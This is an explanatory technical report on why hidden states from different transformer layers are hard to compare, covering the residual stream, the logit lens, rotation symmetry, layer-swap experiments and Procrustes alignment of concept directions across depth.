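# Why representations in different transformer layers are hard to compare, and how they are aligned across depth

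## Layers, the residual stream and the unembedding

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, using a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one list of numbers for every word or word fragment in the text, changes it, and passes on a list of the same length. Researchers who study how these models work would like to know what the lists contain partway up the stack, for example whether layer 12 already holds an answer that the model only outputs after layer 36. Comparing the lists from two layers number by number can be badly misleading, because the layers may encode the same content in different ways even though their lists have the same length. Several methods now exist to make layers comparable, and they all build on a few parts of the transformer and a little geometry.

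### Tokens and hidden states

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, the two models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), whose weights anyone can download, use a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. The larger model has 36 layers and represents each token of a text by a vector (an ordered list) of 2,880 numbers. Each token's first vector comes from a look-up table, the embedding, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary.

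If each word in the prompt "The capital of France is" is one token, the model keeps five vectors, one per position, and updates all five at every layer. The vector at a position is called the residual stream, and its value at layer ℓ is the hidden state h_ℓ. A model with 36 layers has 37 hidden states at each position, from h_0 (the embedding) to h_36. The model predicts the sixth token from the last hidden state at the fifth position, where the vector began as the embedding of "is".

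According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the residual stream at the first layer encodes little more than which token is at that position, and by the last layer it encodes a prediction of the next token. Low and high layers therefore differ partly in content. Layers are harder to compare when the content is the same but is encoded differently.

### What a layer adds

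A layer does not replace the hidden state. It computes a new vector from it and adds that on, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write as

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

Here F_ℓ is everything that layer ℓ computes, and the vector F_ℓ(h_ℓ) is the layer's write. Applying the formula repeatedly shows that any hidden state is the embedding plus all the writes so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made it standard to view the residual stream as a channel that every layer reads from and writes to, and that does no processing of its own. A layer reads by multiplying the hidden state by a learned matrix, and writes by multiplying its result by another learned matrix and adding the product to the stream.

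Information stays in the residual stream until something removes it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) claims that the additive form ensures that information survives from layer to layer, but this seems too strong because a later write can cancel an earlier one. Elhage and colleagues found hints of this in some neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, so that they read whatever lies along a direction and write its negative.

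Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and F_ℓ is the sum of their outputs. The attention block contains several attention heads (64 in gpt-oss-120b). Each head takes the hidden states at the current and earlier positions, computes a weight for each, transforms them with a matrix, and writes the weighted sum to the current position. The feed-forward block multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, usually producing a longer vector, applies a simple non-linear function to each number, and uses another matrix to return the result to the original length. *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024), a set of course notes, stresses that the feed-forward block does this at every position separately, so only attention can carry information from "France" to "is". Because of the attention block, F_ℓ also depends on the hidden states at earlier positions, which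 the formula above doesn't show explicitly.

The residual stream is a sum of more and more vectors, so its length tends to grow with depth. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) gives this as the reason why the model has to normalise it. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the vector's mean from each number, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. RMSNorm, which gpt-oss uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that modern models normalise before each block. The block gets a normalised copy, and the running sum is unchanged. A block therefore responds to the direction of the hidden state and hardly at all to its length. A write of fixed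 length also matters less in later layers, because it changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

Some recent models do not use a plain sum. DeepSeek V4-Pro and V4-Flash have four parallel residual streams, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, and at every layer a learned matrix mixes the streams before the layer adds its output. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the signal is kept stable across layers by requiring the matrix to have non-negative entries and every row and column to sum to one. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream, so they do not carry over directly to these models.

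### From the last hidden state to a word

After the final layer the model normalises the hidden state once more and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding W_U. This matrix has one row per vocabulary token. The score of a token, its logit, is the dot product of its row with the hidden state: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the products. The logit is large when the hidden state points along the token's row, so each row amounts to a read-out direction for its token. The softmax function then turns the logits z_1, z_2, … into probabilities:

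p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + …)

Only differences between logits count here. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were.

Elhage and colleagues warn against reading the unembedding W_U as the inverse of the embedding, despite its name. They consider a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding of the current token goes straight to the unembedding. At best, such a model reproduces how often each token follows each other token. The embedding of "Barack" should then score highly along the read-out direction of "Obama", but there is no reason for it to score highly along that of "Barack". In gpt-oss-120b, the two matrices also have separate weights. Each has 201,088 × 2,880 parameters, about 579 million, and OpenAI counts 1.16 billion for the pair.

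W_U is linear, so it can be applied to each term of the sum separately. A token's final logit then splits into one contribution from the embedding and one from each write, as Ferrando and colleagues show (with the scale factor of the last normalisation held fixed). Loftus and colleagues conclude that one can interpret any point of the residual stream in terms of logits. The algebra is right, but training compares only the final probabilities with the actual next token, so it does not require a hidden state in the middle of the stack to make sense when multiplied by W_U.

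### Concepts as directions

A hidden state has to encode many things at once, and much interpretability research assumes that it does so by addition. Under this assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, every concept has its own vector, and the hidden state is the sum of the vectors of the concepts present. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes this as h = c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n. Early evidence came from word vectors. The vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" roughly equals "king" minus "queen", so the difference seems to isolate gender regardless of the nouns used. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) also cites evidence from probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a chosen property from hidden states. A linear probe can estimate, for instance, whether the model's output will be in French, and its weights form a direction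 in the space of hidden states.

How far the linear representation hypothesis holds depends on the version. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that it is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Anyone comparing layers has to choose among them. For example, if layer 12 encodes Paris along one direction and layer 36 along another, the choice determines whether these count as one representation or two.

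In theory, the individual numbers in a residual stream vector have no meaning of their own. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. In practice, some coordinates are special. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, and rules out normalisation and rounding error as causes. Directions are still a better unit of analysis than single coordinates. In this report, a layer's frame is the set of directions in which it encodes concepts.

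### Cosine, covariance and KL divergence

Comparisons between layers lean on three standard quantities.

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space usually have a cosine near 0. In 2,880 dimensions, its magnitude is typically about 0.02.

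The covariance of two coordinates, measured over many hidden states, is positive if they tend to rise and fall together, negative if one tends to rise as the other falls, and near zero if they do neither. The covariance matrix contains the covariances of all pairs of coordinates and describes the shape of the cloud formed by a layer's hidden states.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions p and q over the same tokens. It is the sum over all tokens i of p_i · log(p_i / q_i). It is zero when p and q are equal and grows as q puts too little probability on tokens that p favours. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits.

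### Paris and Rome in two dimensions

Now shrink the model until it fits on paper. The residual stream has two numbers instead of 2,880, and the vocabulary has two tokens, Paris and Rome. The unembedding reads Paris along (1,0) and Rome along (0,1), so the logit of Paris is simply the first number in the hidden state and the logit of Rome the second. (The example leaves out normalisation. Plain RMSNorm would rescale these vectors without turning them.)

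An intermediate layer of this model has a different frame. When the answer is Paris its hidden state is (0,2), and when the answer is Rome it is (−2,0). Both lie a quarter turn anticlockwise from the direction that the unembedding reads. A later layer then adds (2,−2) to the Paris state:

(0,2) + (2,−2) = (2,0)

Now the unembedding gives Paris. The same layer adds (2,2) to the Rome state, which makes it (0,2). A single linear rule, F(x, y) = (y − x, −x − y), produces both writes. The −2 in the first write is a deletion of the kind that Elhage and colleagues suspected. It removes the old encoding of Paris, and the 2 adds the new one.

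| Layer | Content | Hidden state | Logit of Paris | Logit of Rome | Token that the unembedding gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | Paris | (0,2) | 0 | 2 | Rome (88%) |
| Intermediate | Rome | (−2,0) | −2 | 0 | Rome (88%) |
| Last | Paris | (2,0) | 2 | 0 | Paris (88%) |
| Last | Rome | (0,2) | 0 | 2 | Rome (88%) |

The two Paris states carry the same content, but their cosine is (0 × 2 + 2 × 0) / (2 × 2) = 0, so by cosine alone they are as unrelated as two random directions. The vector (0,2) appears in the table once for Paris and once for Rome, and the cosine between those two states is 1.

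The logit lens, a popular technique, multiplies an intermediate hidden state by the unembedding. Here it turns the early Paris state into Rome with 88% probability, a KL divergence of about 2.2 bits from the model's final prediction. The second row is in some ways worse. The early Rome state also comes out as Rome, so an experimenter who tested only prompts about Italy would think the method worked perfectly, even though it returns Rome at this layer whatever the answer is. The experimenter could get a hint of the problem from the covariance of the two coordinates, which is +1 at the intermediate layer and −1 at the last if the two cities come up equally often. The angle between Paris and Rome would not help, because it is a right angle at both layers.

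The early Paris state is complete, and any block whose input weights treat (0,1) as Paris can use it correctly. It is misread only when someone outside the model reads it in the last layer's frame. That mistake also distorts credit, because the intermediate layer's (0,2) contributes nothing to the Paris logit and the later write contributes all of it, even though that write only rotated an answer that was already there. The quarter turn is invented for this example, but Belrose and colleagues note that features "may be represented differently at different layers" of real models too, and nobody has written down the frames of a real model. To judge a claim that layer 12 already holds the answer, or that layer 30 produced it, we need to know which directions were examined and how anyone could know they were the right ones for that layer.

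## What it means for two layers to share a space

Every hidden state in gpt-oss-120b is a list of 2,880 numbers, so all the layers share the same vector space in the literal sense. People often say that layers are hard to compare because they have different semantic spaces, and they usually mean one of five other things. The layers may encode different information, or the same information in different coordinates. The angles between concepts may differ from one layer to the other, later layers may use the two layers' vectors differently, or one layer may be further from the output. Two layers can differ in some of these respects and agree in others, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one difference for evidence of another.

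### Five readings of the claim

Layers differ in the information they encode. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (2025) found that information about the future tense peaked in layers 3 to 5, whereas information about the perfect tense rose until layer 14 and then stayed at its maximum, so the layers from 14 on did not differ in this respect. Information about how two items relate peaked in layers 12 to 16, dipped, and peaked again in layers 25 to 33, so distant layers can have more in common with each other than with the layers in between. *Multi-Scale Manifold Alignment for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in BERT, an older language model, layers 0 to 4 are best for identifying parts of speech and layers 9 to 12 for classifying topics. It concludes that "semantic stratification is intrinsic to Transformer architectures".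 But a probe trained separately on each layer adapts to that layer's coordinates, so results like these don't show whether layers 4 and 9 encode a noun along the same direction.

In the Paris example, the two layers represent the same information in different coordinates, (0,2) at the intermediate layer and (2,0) at the last. This explanation doesn't apply where the layers in between write almost nothing to the residual stream, because a vector that passes through unchanged keeps its coordinates. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) cites earlier observations that the last layers often barely update the residual stream.

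The geometry between concepts can also change across layers. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) measured the cosine similarity between the centres of the regions that different languages occupy in a multilingual model's hidden states. The languages were relatively far apart in the first and last few layers and closer together in the middle. No rotation could turn one arrangement into the other, because rotations preserve angles. In the two-dimensional example, by contrast, Paris and Rome are at right angles at both layers, so the geometry is the same although the coordinates differ.

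Identical vectors at different layers can have different effects because different weights process them afterward. In the example, (0,2) leads to Paris if the later layer still has to run and to Rome if the unembedding is applied to it directly. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) tested for this in GPT-2-Medium by overwriting the weights of one layer with those of another. With layers 0 and 1, the model's predictions changed by a KL divergence of 2.60 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With layers 4 and 5 they changed by only 0.036 nats, so those two layers seem to transform their inputs in much the same way.

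Finally, layers can differ in how close they are to the output. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) measures this in small 12-layer models by applying the final normalisation and the unembedding to intermediate vectors, then taking the angle between the resulting logits and the model's final logits. The angle is about 75° for the residual stream in the middle of the stack and, by definition, 0° for the last hidden state. Through much of the stack, the angle stays flat while the concept directions keep turning from layer to layer, so those layers have different frames even though they are equally far from the output.

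### The case for a shared space

A standard transformer is built so that layers only add to the residual stream, which is one reason to expect them to share a space. Layer 30 receives what layer 5 wrote together with what layer 29 wrote, and reads both with the same input weights. If the two earlier layers encoded "the answer is Paris" along different directions, layer 30 would have to detect both. It seems more economical for all layers to use one direction, but nothing forces them to. Layer 30 may have enough spare weights to detect both directions, or a layer in between may have deleted the old encoding and written a new one.

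A plain multilayer perceptron has no residual stream, so it has no such pressure. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes how one can shuffle the units of each hidden layer with its own permutation P_ℓ, replace the weights W_ℓ with P_ℓ W_ℓ P_(ℓ−1)^T, shuffle the biases to match, and get exactly the same outputs. Unit 7 in one layer therefore has no particular relation to unit 7 in the next.

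*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* went further and treated every layer's hidden state as if it were the last layer's output, multiplying it by the embedding matrix to get vocabulary tokens. It describes this as a consequence of the residual view. But a layer may encode content along a direction that the unembedding maps to tokens with a different meaning, as with the early Paris state.

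The remaining premise is empirical. Middle layers still work surprisingly well when neighbouring layers are removed or the order is changed. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known tests in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, mainly on Llama2-7B (32 layers) and BERT-Large (24 layers). They didn't change the trained weights, apart from the usual fine-tuning in BERT's evaluation. In Llama2-7B, they skipped single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, so that layer 6, for example, received the output of layer 4. The model still performed fairly well, except when they changed the first or last few layers.

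They then altered whole blocks of middle layers in Llama2-7B and tested the model on science questions, common sense, word prediction and school mathematics. They scaled the scores so that 0 was chance and 1 was the intact model's score.

| What the experimenters did to the middle layers | Effect on the median score |
|---|---|
| Skipped them | Gradual decline |
| Replaced each with a copy of the centre layer | Worst by far, soon down to chance |
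| Ran them in reverse order | Gradual decline, better than skipping |
| Ran them in random order (average of 10 orders) | Better than reversing |
| Ran them all on the same input and averaged the results | Better than skipping, worse than reversing |
| Did the same three times over, feeding the average back in | Least damage, with random order close behind |

Most variants hurt performance more on mathematics than on common-sense tasks. In one word problem, the model with parallel layers set up the calculation correctly but computed 16.50 × 3 as 50.50. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B, but the changes hurt Pythia-6.9B more, especially reordering the layers.

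Sun and colleagues also computed the average cosine between the hidden states of different layers. In the 40-layer Llama2-13B, they saw four or five groups: layer 0, layers 1 to 3, the large middle group, and the last layer or two. They concluded that there may be three representation spaces, for the beginning, middle and end of the stack, and that the middle layers share one.

### How much the swaps show

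The cosines are weak evidence by themselves, because a component shared by all hidden states can dominate them. If we add (10,10) to every state in the Paris example, the early Paris state becomes (10,12) and the late one becomes (12,10). Their cosine rises from 0 to 0.98, although the quarter turn is still there. Sun and colleagues consider a low cosine more informative than a high one, and put more weight on how well the similarity groups match the results of skipping layers.

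A model can also tolerate skipping a single layer without its layers sharing a frame. Suppose the frame turned by 29° at each layer, about what Oskin measured in his small models. If a layer received its input one step early, cos 29°, or 87%, of each concept would still lie along the direction that layer reads. Two steps early, the figure would be 53% if the turns added up. A model whose frame drifts steadily can therefore tolerate local swaps even if the frames at the two ends of the middle block are very different.

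Reordering layers provides stronger evidence. In Llama2-7B, running the middle layers in reverse or random order worked better than skipping them. If distant middle layers had unrelated frames, a layer that ran much too early would process its input incorrectly and write something close to noise, so skipping it should work better. Part of the benefit might come from a roughly constant component of each write, which would keep the stream in the range later layers need, regardless of how much information they can extract from it. Still, the result is decent evidence that the middle layers share much of their frame.

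The result doesn't hold for all transformers. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) shuffled and reversed the layers of transformers that make predictions from tables of data. Accuracy over 60 datasets fell from 0.806 to 0.650 with shuffling and to 0.682 with reversal. Reversal therefore did less harm than shuffling, whereas it did more in Llama2-7B.

Later work on language models by Garcia suggests that "swapping" covers two different tests: replacement, which copies one layer's weights into another's slot, and interchange, which exchanges two layers' positions so that both still run. Replacing one layer of GPT-2-Medium with another degraded the model by less than 0.1 nats for 98 of the 276 possible pairs, mostly among layers 3 to 12, and by more than 2 nats for every pair that included the first or last layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of the 31 neighbouring pairs were below 0.05 nats. In Qwen3-8B,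 no pair was below 0.1 nats.

Interchange never did more damage than replacement in these tests. In Qwen3-8B, removing the three layers that interchange marked as redundant raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 10.2%, compared with 48.1% for the three that replacement marked. In Llama-3.1-8B the two choices were equally good. The absolute values for GPT-2-Medium need some caution because the same table gives inconsistent figures for layers 4 and 5. It lists 0.036 as the larger of the two directions and 0.001 as the average of both, but if neither value is negative, the average must be at least 0.018.

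Neither test measures frames directly. If layers i and j can be swapped, layer j writes nearly the same vector whether or not layer i has written first. This may be because they read the stream in the same frame, or because layer j doesn't use what layer i adds. Replacement tests whether two layers perform the same function, and most layers could fail it even if they shared a frame perfectly. Sun and colleagues found this pattern in middle layers, which seem to share a space but can't replace one another in large numbers.

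### Why rotation symmetry does not give each layer its own frame

Elhage and colleagues observed that the residual stream has a rotation symmetry, which means that it has no privileged basis, or preferred set of coordinates. This symmetry doesn't imply that layers use separate spaces, though they may well do so in some models. A common argument makes that inference, reasoning that nothing ties layer 25 to the directions used at layer 5, so each layer may have its own frame. Oskin's *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes mid-network states as sitting in a "rotated frame" and elsewhere calls the stream a channel with no privileged basis, but it does not derive one claim from the other.

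To see why, try to give a layer different rotations before and after it, R_a and R_b, without changing what the model computes. The original layer turns h into h + F(h). In the rotated model the state arrives as R_a h and has to leave as

R_b h + R_b F(h)

The second term is easy to match, because the layer's input weights can undo R_a and its output weights can apply R_b. The first term can't be adjusted this way, because the stream carries R_a h past the layer and no weights act on it. The sum is therefore correct only if R_a h = R_b h for every hidden state h, which means R_a = R_b if the hidden states span the whole space. The same reasoning applies at every later layer.

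*ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for a whole transformer with RMSNorm. Every matrix that reads the stream is multiplied by R^T and every matrix that writes to it by R, with the same R for the embedding, all the layers and the unembedding. Once its learned scale is moved into the neighbouring matrices, RMSNorm only divides by a length, which rotation preserves. LayerNorm also subtracts a mean, but *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the neighbouring matrices can absorb that step too. For an idealised class of residual networks, *Contravariance Theory* (2026) extends the result from rotations to any invertible matrix, provided all layers share the same one.

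Numerical checks agree with the algebra. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) rotated the stream and adjusted the matrices that read it, and the outputs matched to about 14 decimal places. Without the adjustment, the model computed a different function. Gong and colleagues tried several transformations on a small, randomly initialised transformer. One shared rotation left the predictions essentially as they were, while a separate random rotation for each matrix changed them significantly. (This breaks more than separate frames per layer would, since matrices within one layer then disagree too.)

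A shared rotation doesn't change how layers relate to each other, because it preserves every dot product and angle between h_5 and h_25. For example, rotating the whole Paris model clockwise by a quarter turn moves the early Paris state from (0,2) to (2,0), which lies along the original read-out direction for Paris. But the rotation also moves the read-out direction for Paris to (0,−1) and the one for Rome to (1,0), so the logit lens still returns Rome with 88% probability.

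If the frame changes between two layers, the layers must write that change into the stream. To rotate the stream's content h by R, a layer must add Rh − h, which for a quarter turn is exactly the rule F in the Paris example. Turning a vector through an angle θ takes a write 2·sin(θ/2) times as long as the vector. That is 1.4 times the vector's length for a quarter turn and about half its length for 29°, so drift uses up a good part of what a layer can write. One can also look for this turning in the writes, and Oskin traces it in his models to the layers' own linear response.

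The argument would work for a network without skip connections, which may be why it is appealing. Gong and colleagues note that when the carried term is absent, each layer can have its own R_ℓ as long as the next layer undoes it, much like the permutations in a plain perceptron. This is only approximately true if the carried term is small but still present.

The premise is also only approximately true of trained models, because some of their coordinates are special, as *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes. If the same coordinates stand out at many layers, the layers have that in common.

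### Several streams and repeated layers

The symmetry is slightly different in models with several residual streams. The matrix that mixes the four streams in DeepSeek-V4's models only forms weighted sums of whole vectors, so it is compatible with a rotation shared by all four streams, but generally not with a different rotation for each.

The numbering of the streams, however, is arbitrary at each layer. If we swap streams 2 and 3 after layer 10 and reorder the rows and columns of the mixing matrices to match, the matrices still have non-negative entries with rows and columns that sum to one, and the model computes the same thing. Stream 2 at layer 10 therefore need not correspond to stream 2 at layer 11, so anyone comparing such models layer by layer has to match the streams first.

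A model can also run the same layer many times. When Sun and colleagues replaced the middle layers of Llama2-7B with copies of its centre layer, the hidden states drifted away from one another and their variance rose sharply in the last two layers. Their explanation is that the repeated layer pushes the states out of the shared space. The result would fit equally well if the layer rotates the states slightly, in a way suited to one depth, and these rotations accumulate when it is repeated. Llama2-7B was not trained with repeated layers. In a model that was, the same input weights would read the stream on every pass, which should discourage the block from moving content to directions it cannot read on the next pass.

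### Frames in separately trained models

Two models trained from different random starting weights share no residual stream, and their frames can differ by any rotation. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine published versions of Pythia-70m, a six-layer model with 512 dimensions, which differ in their random seed. He trained a sparse autoencoder on one version and applied it to the hidden states of the others. A sparse autoencoder is a network that reconstructs a hidden state as a sum of a few features. From the third layer on, the reconstruction was worse than guessing the average hidden state. After he fitted one rotation per pair of models at each point in the stack, the autoencoder recovered between 85% and 99% of the variance.

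The fitted rotations look random. Their distance from the identity, by a standard measure, averages 31.99, and two unrelated coordinate frames in 512 dimensions should give 32.00. For the rotation between an early and a late checkpoint of a single training run, the distance was 16.81, so the frame also moves during training, about half as far by this measure.

A rotation doesn't fully account for the mismatch. Even after the correction, the average correlation between a feature's activity in one model and in another was only 0.25 to 0.44. The similarity before any rotation also conflicts with this explanation. At least 99% of the features at intermediate layers had a counterpart in the other model with a cosine above 0.5, and the best matches averaged over 0.9. If the frames differed by a random rotation, the best matches should be below 0.2. McCann suggests that the output directions of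 the autoencoders align while their input directions do not, but this doesn't resolve the conflict because both belong to the same hidden states. The failed transfer is better evidence that the frames differ, since it tests whether the features work in the other model.

Two models can differ in their middle layers even when their input and output layers agree. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) suggested that the residual stream might tie a network's basis to its input embedding. McCann also trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of brackets, giving all of them the same frozen embedding and output matrices. The autoencoder still failed to transfer at every internal point until he fitted a rotation. Oskin aligned two of his 12-layer models by their read-out directions, which should remove the freedom that the symmetry allows, but their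 concept directions were still about 90° apart, no closer than chance. So the read-out does not seem to determine which directions the middle layers use for concepts, and at least one of the two models must have a middle frame unrelated to the one its output would suggest.

Theus and colleagues report somewhat contrary evidence. They align the residual streams of two models with a single rotation for the whole stack, reordering only the attention heads and feed-forward neurons layer by layer. They report that blending the weights of two separately trained GPT-2 models then causes little or no loss in performance at any ratio. That would be surprising if the middle layers still had unrelated frames after the alignment. However, all of these models are small, and one group measured weights while the other measured concept directions. Running both tests on the same pair of models would show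 whether a single rotation is enough.

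## How concept directions change with depth

Two separately trained models can represent the same concept along unrelated directions. Within one model, the residual stream connects the layers, so a concept's direction should differ less between them. Several researchers have measured this difference, and they agree that directions change a lot with depth but disagree on the rate. For 12-layer models of the same design, one estimate is 29° per layer and another works out to more than 60°.

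### Covariance and the origin of the term

In research on language models, the term representational drift goes back to Belrose and colleagues, who compared the layers of Pythia 12B by their covariance matrices. They treated each matrix as one long list of numbers and took the cosine:

similarity(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ · ‖B‖)

Here ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖A‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Hidden states get longer with depth, so dividing by the norms keeps differences in overall scale from affecting the comparison.

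At first, two coordinates dominated the result. Transformers often have a few coordinates with enormous variance, and in Pythia 12B two of them appear at layer 4. Suppose one coordinate out of 2,880 has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. Its variance is 10,000, so it adds 100 million to ⟨A, B⟩, while the other 2,879 coordinates together add about 3,000. Two layers that share this coordinate will have a similarity of almost exactly 1, whatever the rest of their frames look like, and a layer without it will seem unrelated to both. After Belrose and colleagues removed the two coordinates, similarity declined smoothly as the layers got further apart, except for a sharp change that they often saw at the final layer.

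This measure would detect the quarter turn in the Paris example. The covariance matrix has rows (1,1) and (1,1) at the intermediate layer and (1,−1) and (−1,1) at the last layer, so the products of matching entries sum to 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. The measure would not detect a half turn, which reverses every concept direction but leaves the covariance matrix unchanged. It would also register a change if a layer added new content without moving what was already there.

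The covariances show that the layers' statistics drift apart, which is weaker than showing that concept directions change. As part of their tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues trained an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) from each layer to the last, then applied each map to states from other layers. The maps still worked fairly well on neighbouring layers, but prediction error tended to be higher when the two layers' covariance matrices were less similar, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and error. The drift therefore matters to methods that depend on directions.

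### Following single concepts

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured the directions of 17 concepts, including certainty, negation and sentiment, at every layer of 29 models. For each concept, he used about 250 pairs of sentences written by language models. One sentence in each pair expressed the concept, and the other was similar but did not. At every layer, he averaged the last token's hidden states separately for the two groups and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the concept's direction at that layer.

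Henry then divided the layers into regions. For each layer, he computed how far apart the two averages were, relative to the spread within the groups. This separation rises and falls with depth, often more than once, and a region runs from one dip to the next. A concept had 2.21 regions per model on average. His main statistic is the absolute cosine between a concept's directions at the first and last layers of a region.

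The cosine averaged 0.285, an angle of about 73°, over all 493 combinations of concept and model, and more than nine in ten were below 0.5. Imprecise estimates of the directions could also lower the cosine, so Henry split the sentence pairs in half and estimated each direction twice at the same layer. In seven models, the two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970, or about 14°, which is roughly the value to expect between layers if a concept's direction didn't change.

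The comparison is somewhat unfair, as Henry acknowledges, because he measured the 0.970 at the layer where the separation peaks, and directions are harder to estimate at the start of a region. If a concept's direction never changed and the errors at the two layers were independent, the cosine between its two half-sample estimates at the first layer would have to be below about 0.1 to bring the statistic down to 0.285. That could happen where a concept is barely detectable at the start of a region, but it seems unlikely to explain most of the 493 cases. The results for Gemma-2-2b are less reliable, because that model reached only 0.760 even at the peak layer.

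The 0.285 average also depends on how finely the procedure divides the layers into regions. Directions have less room to turn in a narrow region, and the correlation between a region's width and its cosine was −0.53. Different settings would therefore change the average even for the same models. The largest change between two neighbouring layers is a more robust measure because it hardly depends on width (a correlation of −0.07). On average, it is a turn of about 52°.

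Henry also says that a concept's direction settles at the end of its region, but the evidence for this is weaker. Where there was another layer to compare, the "settled" direction had an average cosine of 0.828 with the direction one layer later, a further turn of about 34°. Settling should also make the layer just after a region a particularly good place to find the concept. In 341 of 493 cases, removing the direction there did reduce the final separation more than removing it at the peak layer. But when Henry compared these layers with others at a similar depth, removing the direction at these layers had the larger effect in only 263 cases, which is no better than chance. I would take "settled" to mean, at most, that the direction is turning more slowly.

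### Fitting one rotation to a whole layer

In Henry's data, each concept direction could be changing in its own way. If the whole coordinate frame rotates instead, a single rotation should map all the concept directions from one layer to the next. Orthogonal Procrustes analysis is the standard way to look for such a rotation.

Take n token positions and put their hidden states at the earlier layer into a matrix X, one per row. Put the states of the same positions at the later layer into Y. Procrustes finds the orthogonal matrix R (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection) for which XR is as close as possible to Y, meaning that ‖XR − Y‖ is as small as possible. There are four steps:

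1. Subtract the average state from every row of X, and do the same for Y.
2. Compute M = XᵀY. Its entries record which coordinates at the earlier layer vary together with which coordinates at the later one.
3. Factor M by singular value decomposition into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and the diagonal matrix Σ contains non-negative stretch factors.
4. Drop the stretch factors and set R = UVᵀ.

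This works because ‖XR − Y‖² equals ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² minus twice the sum of the dot products between each rotated state and its target. A rotation can't change the first two terms, so the best R maximizes that sum, and UVᵀ does this.

For the Paris example we can leave out the first step. X has the rows (0,2) and (−2,0), and Y has the rows (2,0) and (0,2), so M has the rows (0,−4) and (4,0). Both stretch factors are 4, and dropping them gives an R with the rows (0,−1) and (1,0). Multiplying (0,2) by R gives (2,0), and multiplying (−2,0) by R gives (0,2), so the rotation maps both early states exactly onto the late ones.

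If we do subtract the averages, the early states become (1,1) and (−1,−1), which lie on a single line. Reflecting the plane across the horizontal axis then fits the data as well as the quarter turn does. Procrustes will still return one of the best-fitting maps, but the data no longer determine which one. The same happens in a real model if the hidden states vary in fewer directions than the residual stream has dimensions.

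The method also assumes that both layers hold the same content, because it uses rotation to account for as much of the difference between them as possible. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) uses Procrustes to move hidden states into a later layer's coordinates, and is unusually explicit in listing among its assumptions that facts remain facts from one layer to the other.

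### Turning concepts in states that mostly do not turn

Oskin fitted such rotations in his 12-layer models, which have 768 dimensions and 125 million parameters. Each fit used about 250,000 ordinary hidden states, enough to determine the rotation fully, and no information about concepts. The rotation still predicted how the concept directions changed with depth, with an R² (the share of squared variation that a prediction accounts for) of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for predicting no change. A rotation fitted on one set of inputs kept 98% to 99% of this agreement on another.

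These numbers are consistent with the 29° per layer that he reports. If R² is one minus the squared error divided by the squared length, then predicting no change for a direction that has turned by θ gives an R² of 2·cos θ − 1, which is 0.75 for 29°. By the same formula, an R² of 0.93 means that the rotated directions were still about 15° off, so one rotation accounts for most but not all of the movement.

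A fit that returned only noise would also look like a large, very consistent rotation, at the distance McCann found between separately trained models. That distance is √(2d) in Frobenius norm for d dimensions, or about 39 here. A uniform turn of 29° is only 13.9 from no rotation, so Oskin's result is not just noise.

Yet when he applied Procrustes to the whole change between layers, the best rotation captured only 0.38 of it between layers 8 and 11, and 0.33 between layers 1 and 6. As a check, he inserted an artificial rotation between two layers, and the method recovered it with a score of 1.00. He concludes that rotation "is therefore not an operation this network performs". This is hard to reconcile with a frame that turns 29° at every layer unless we distinguish concepts from whole states.

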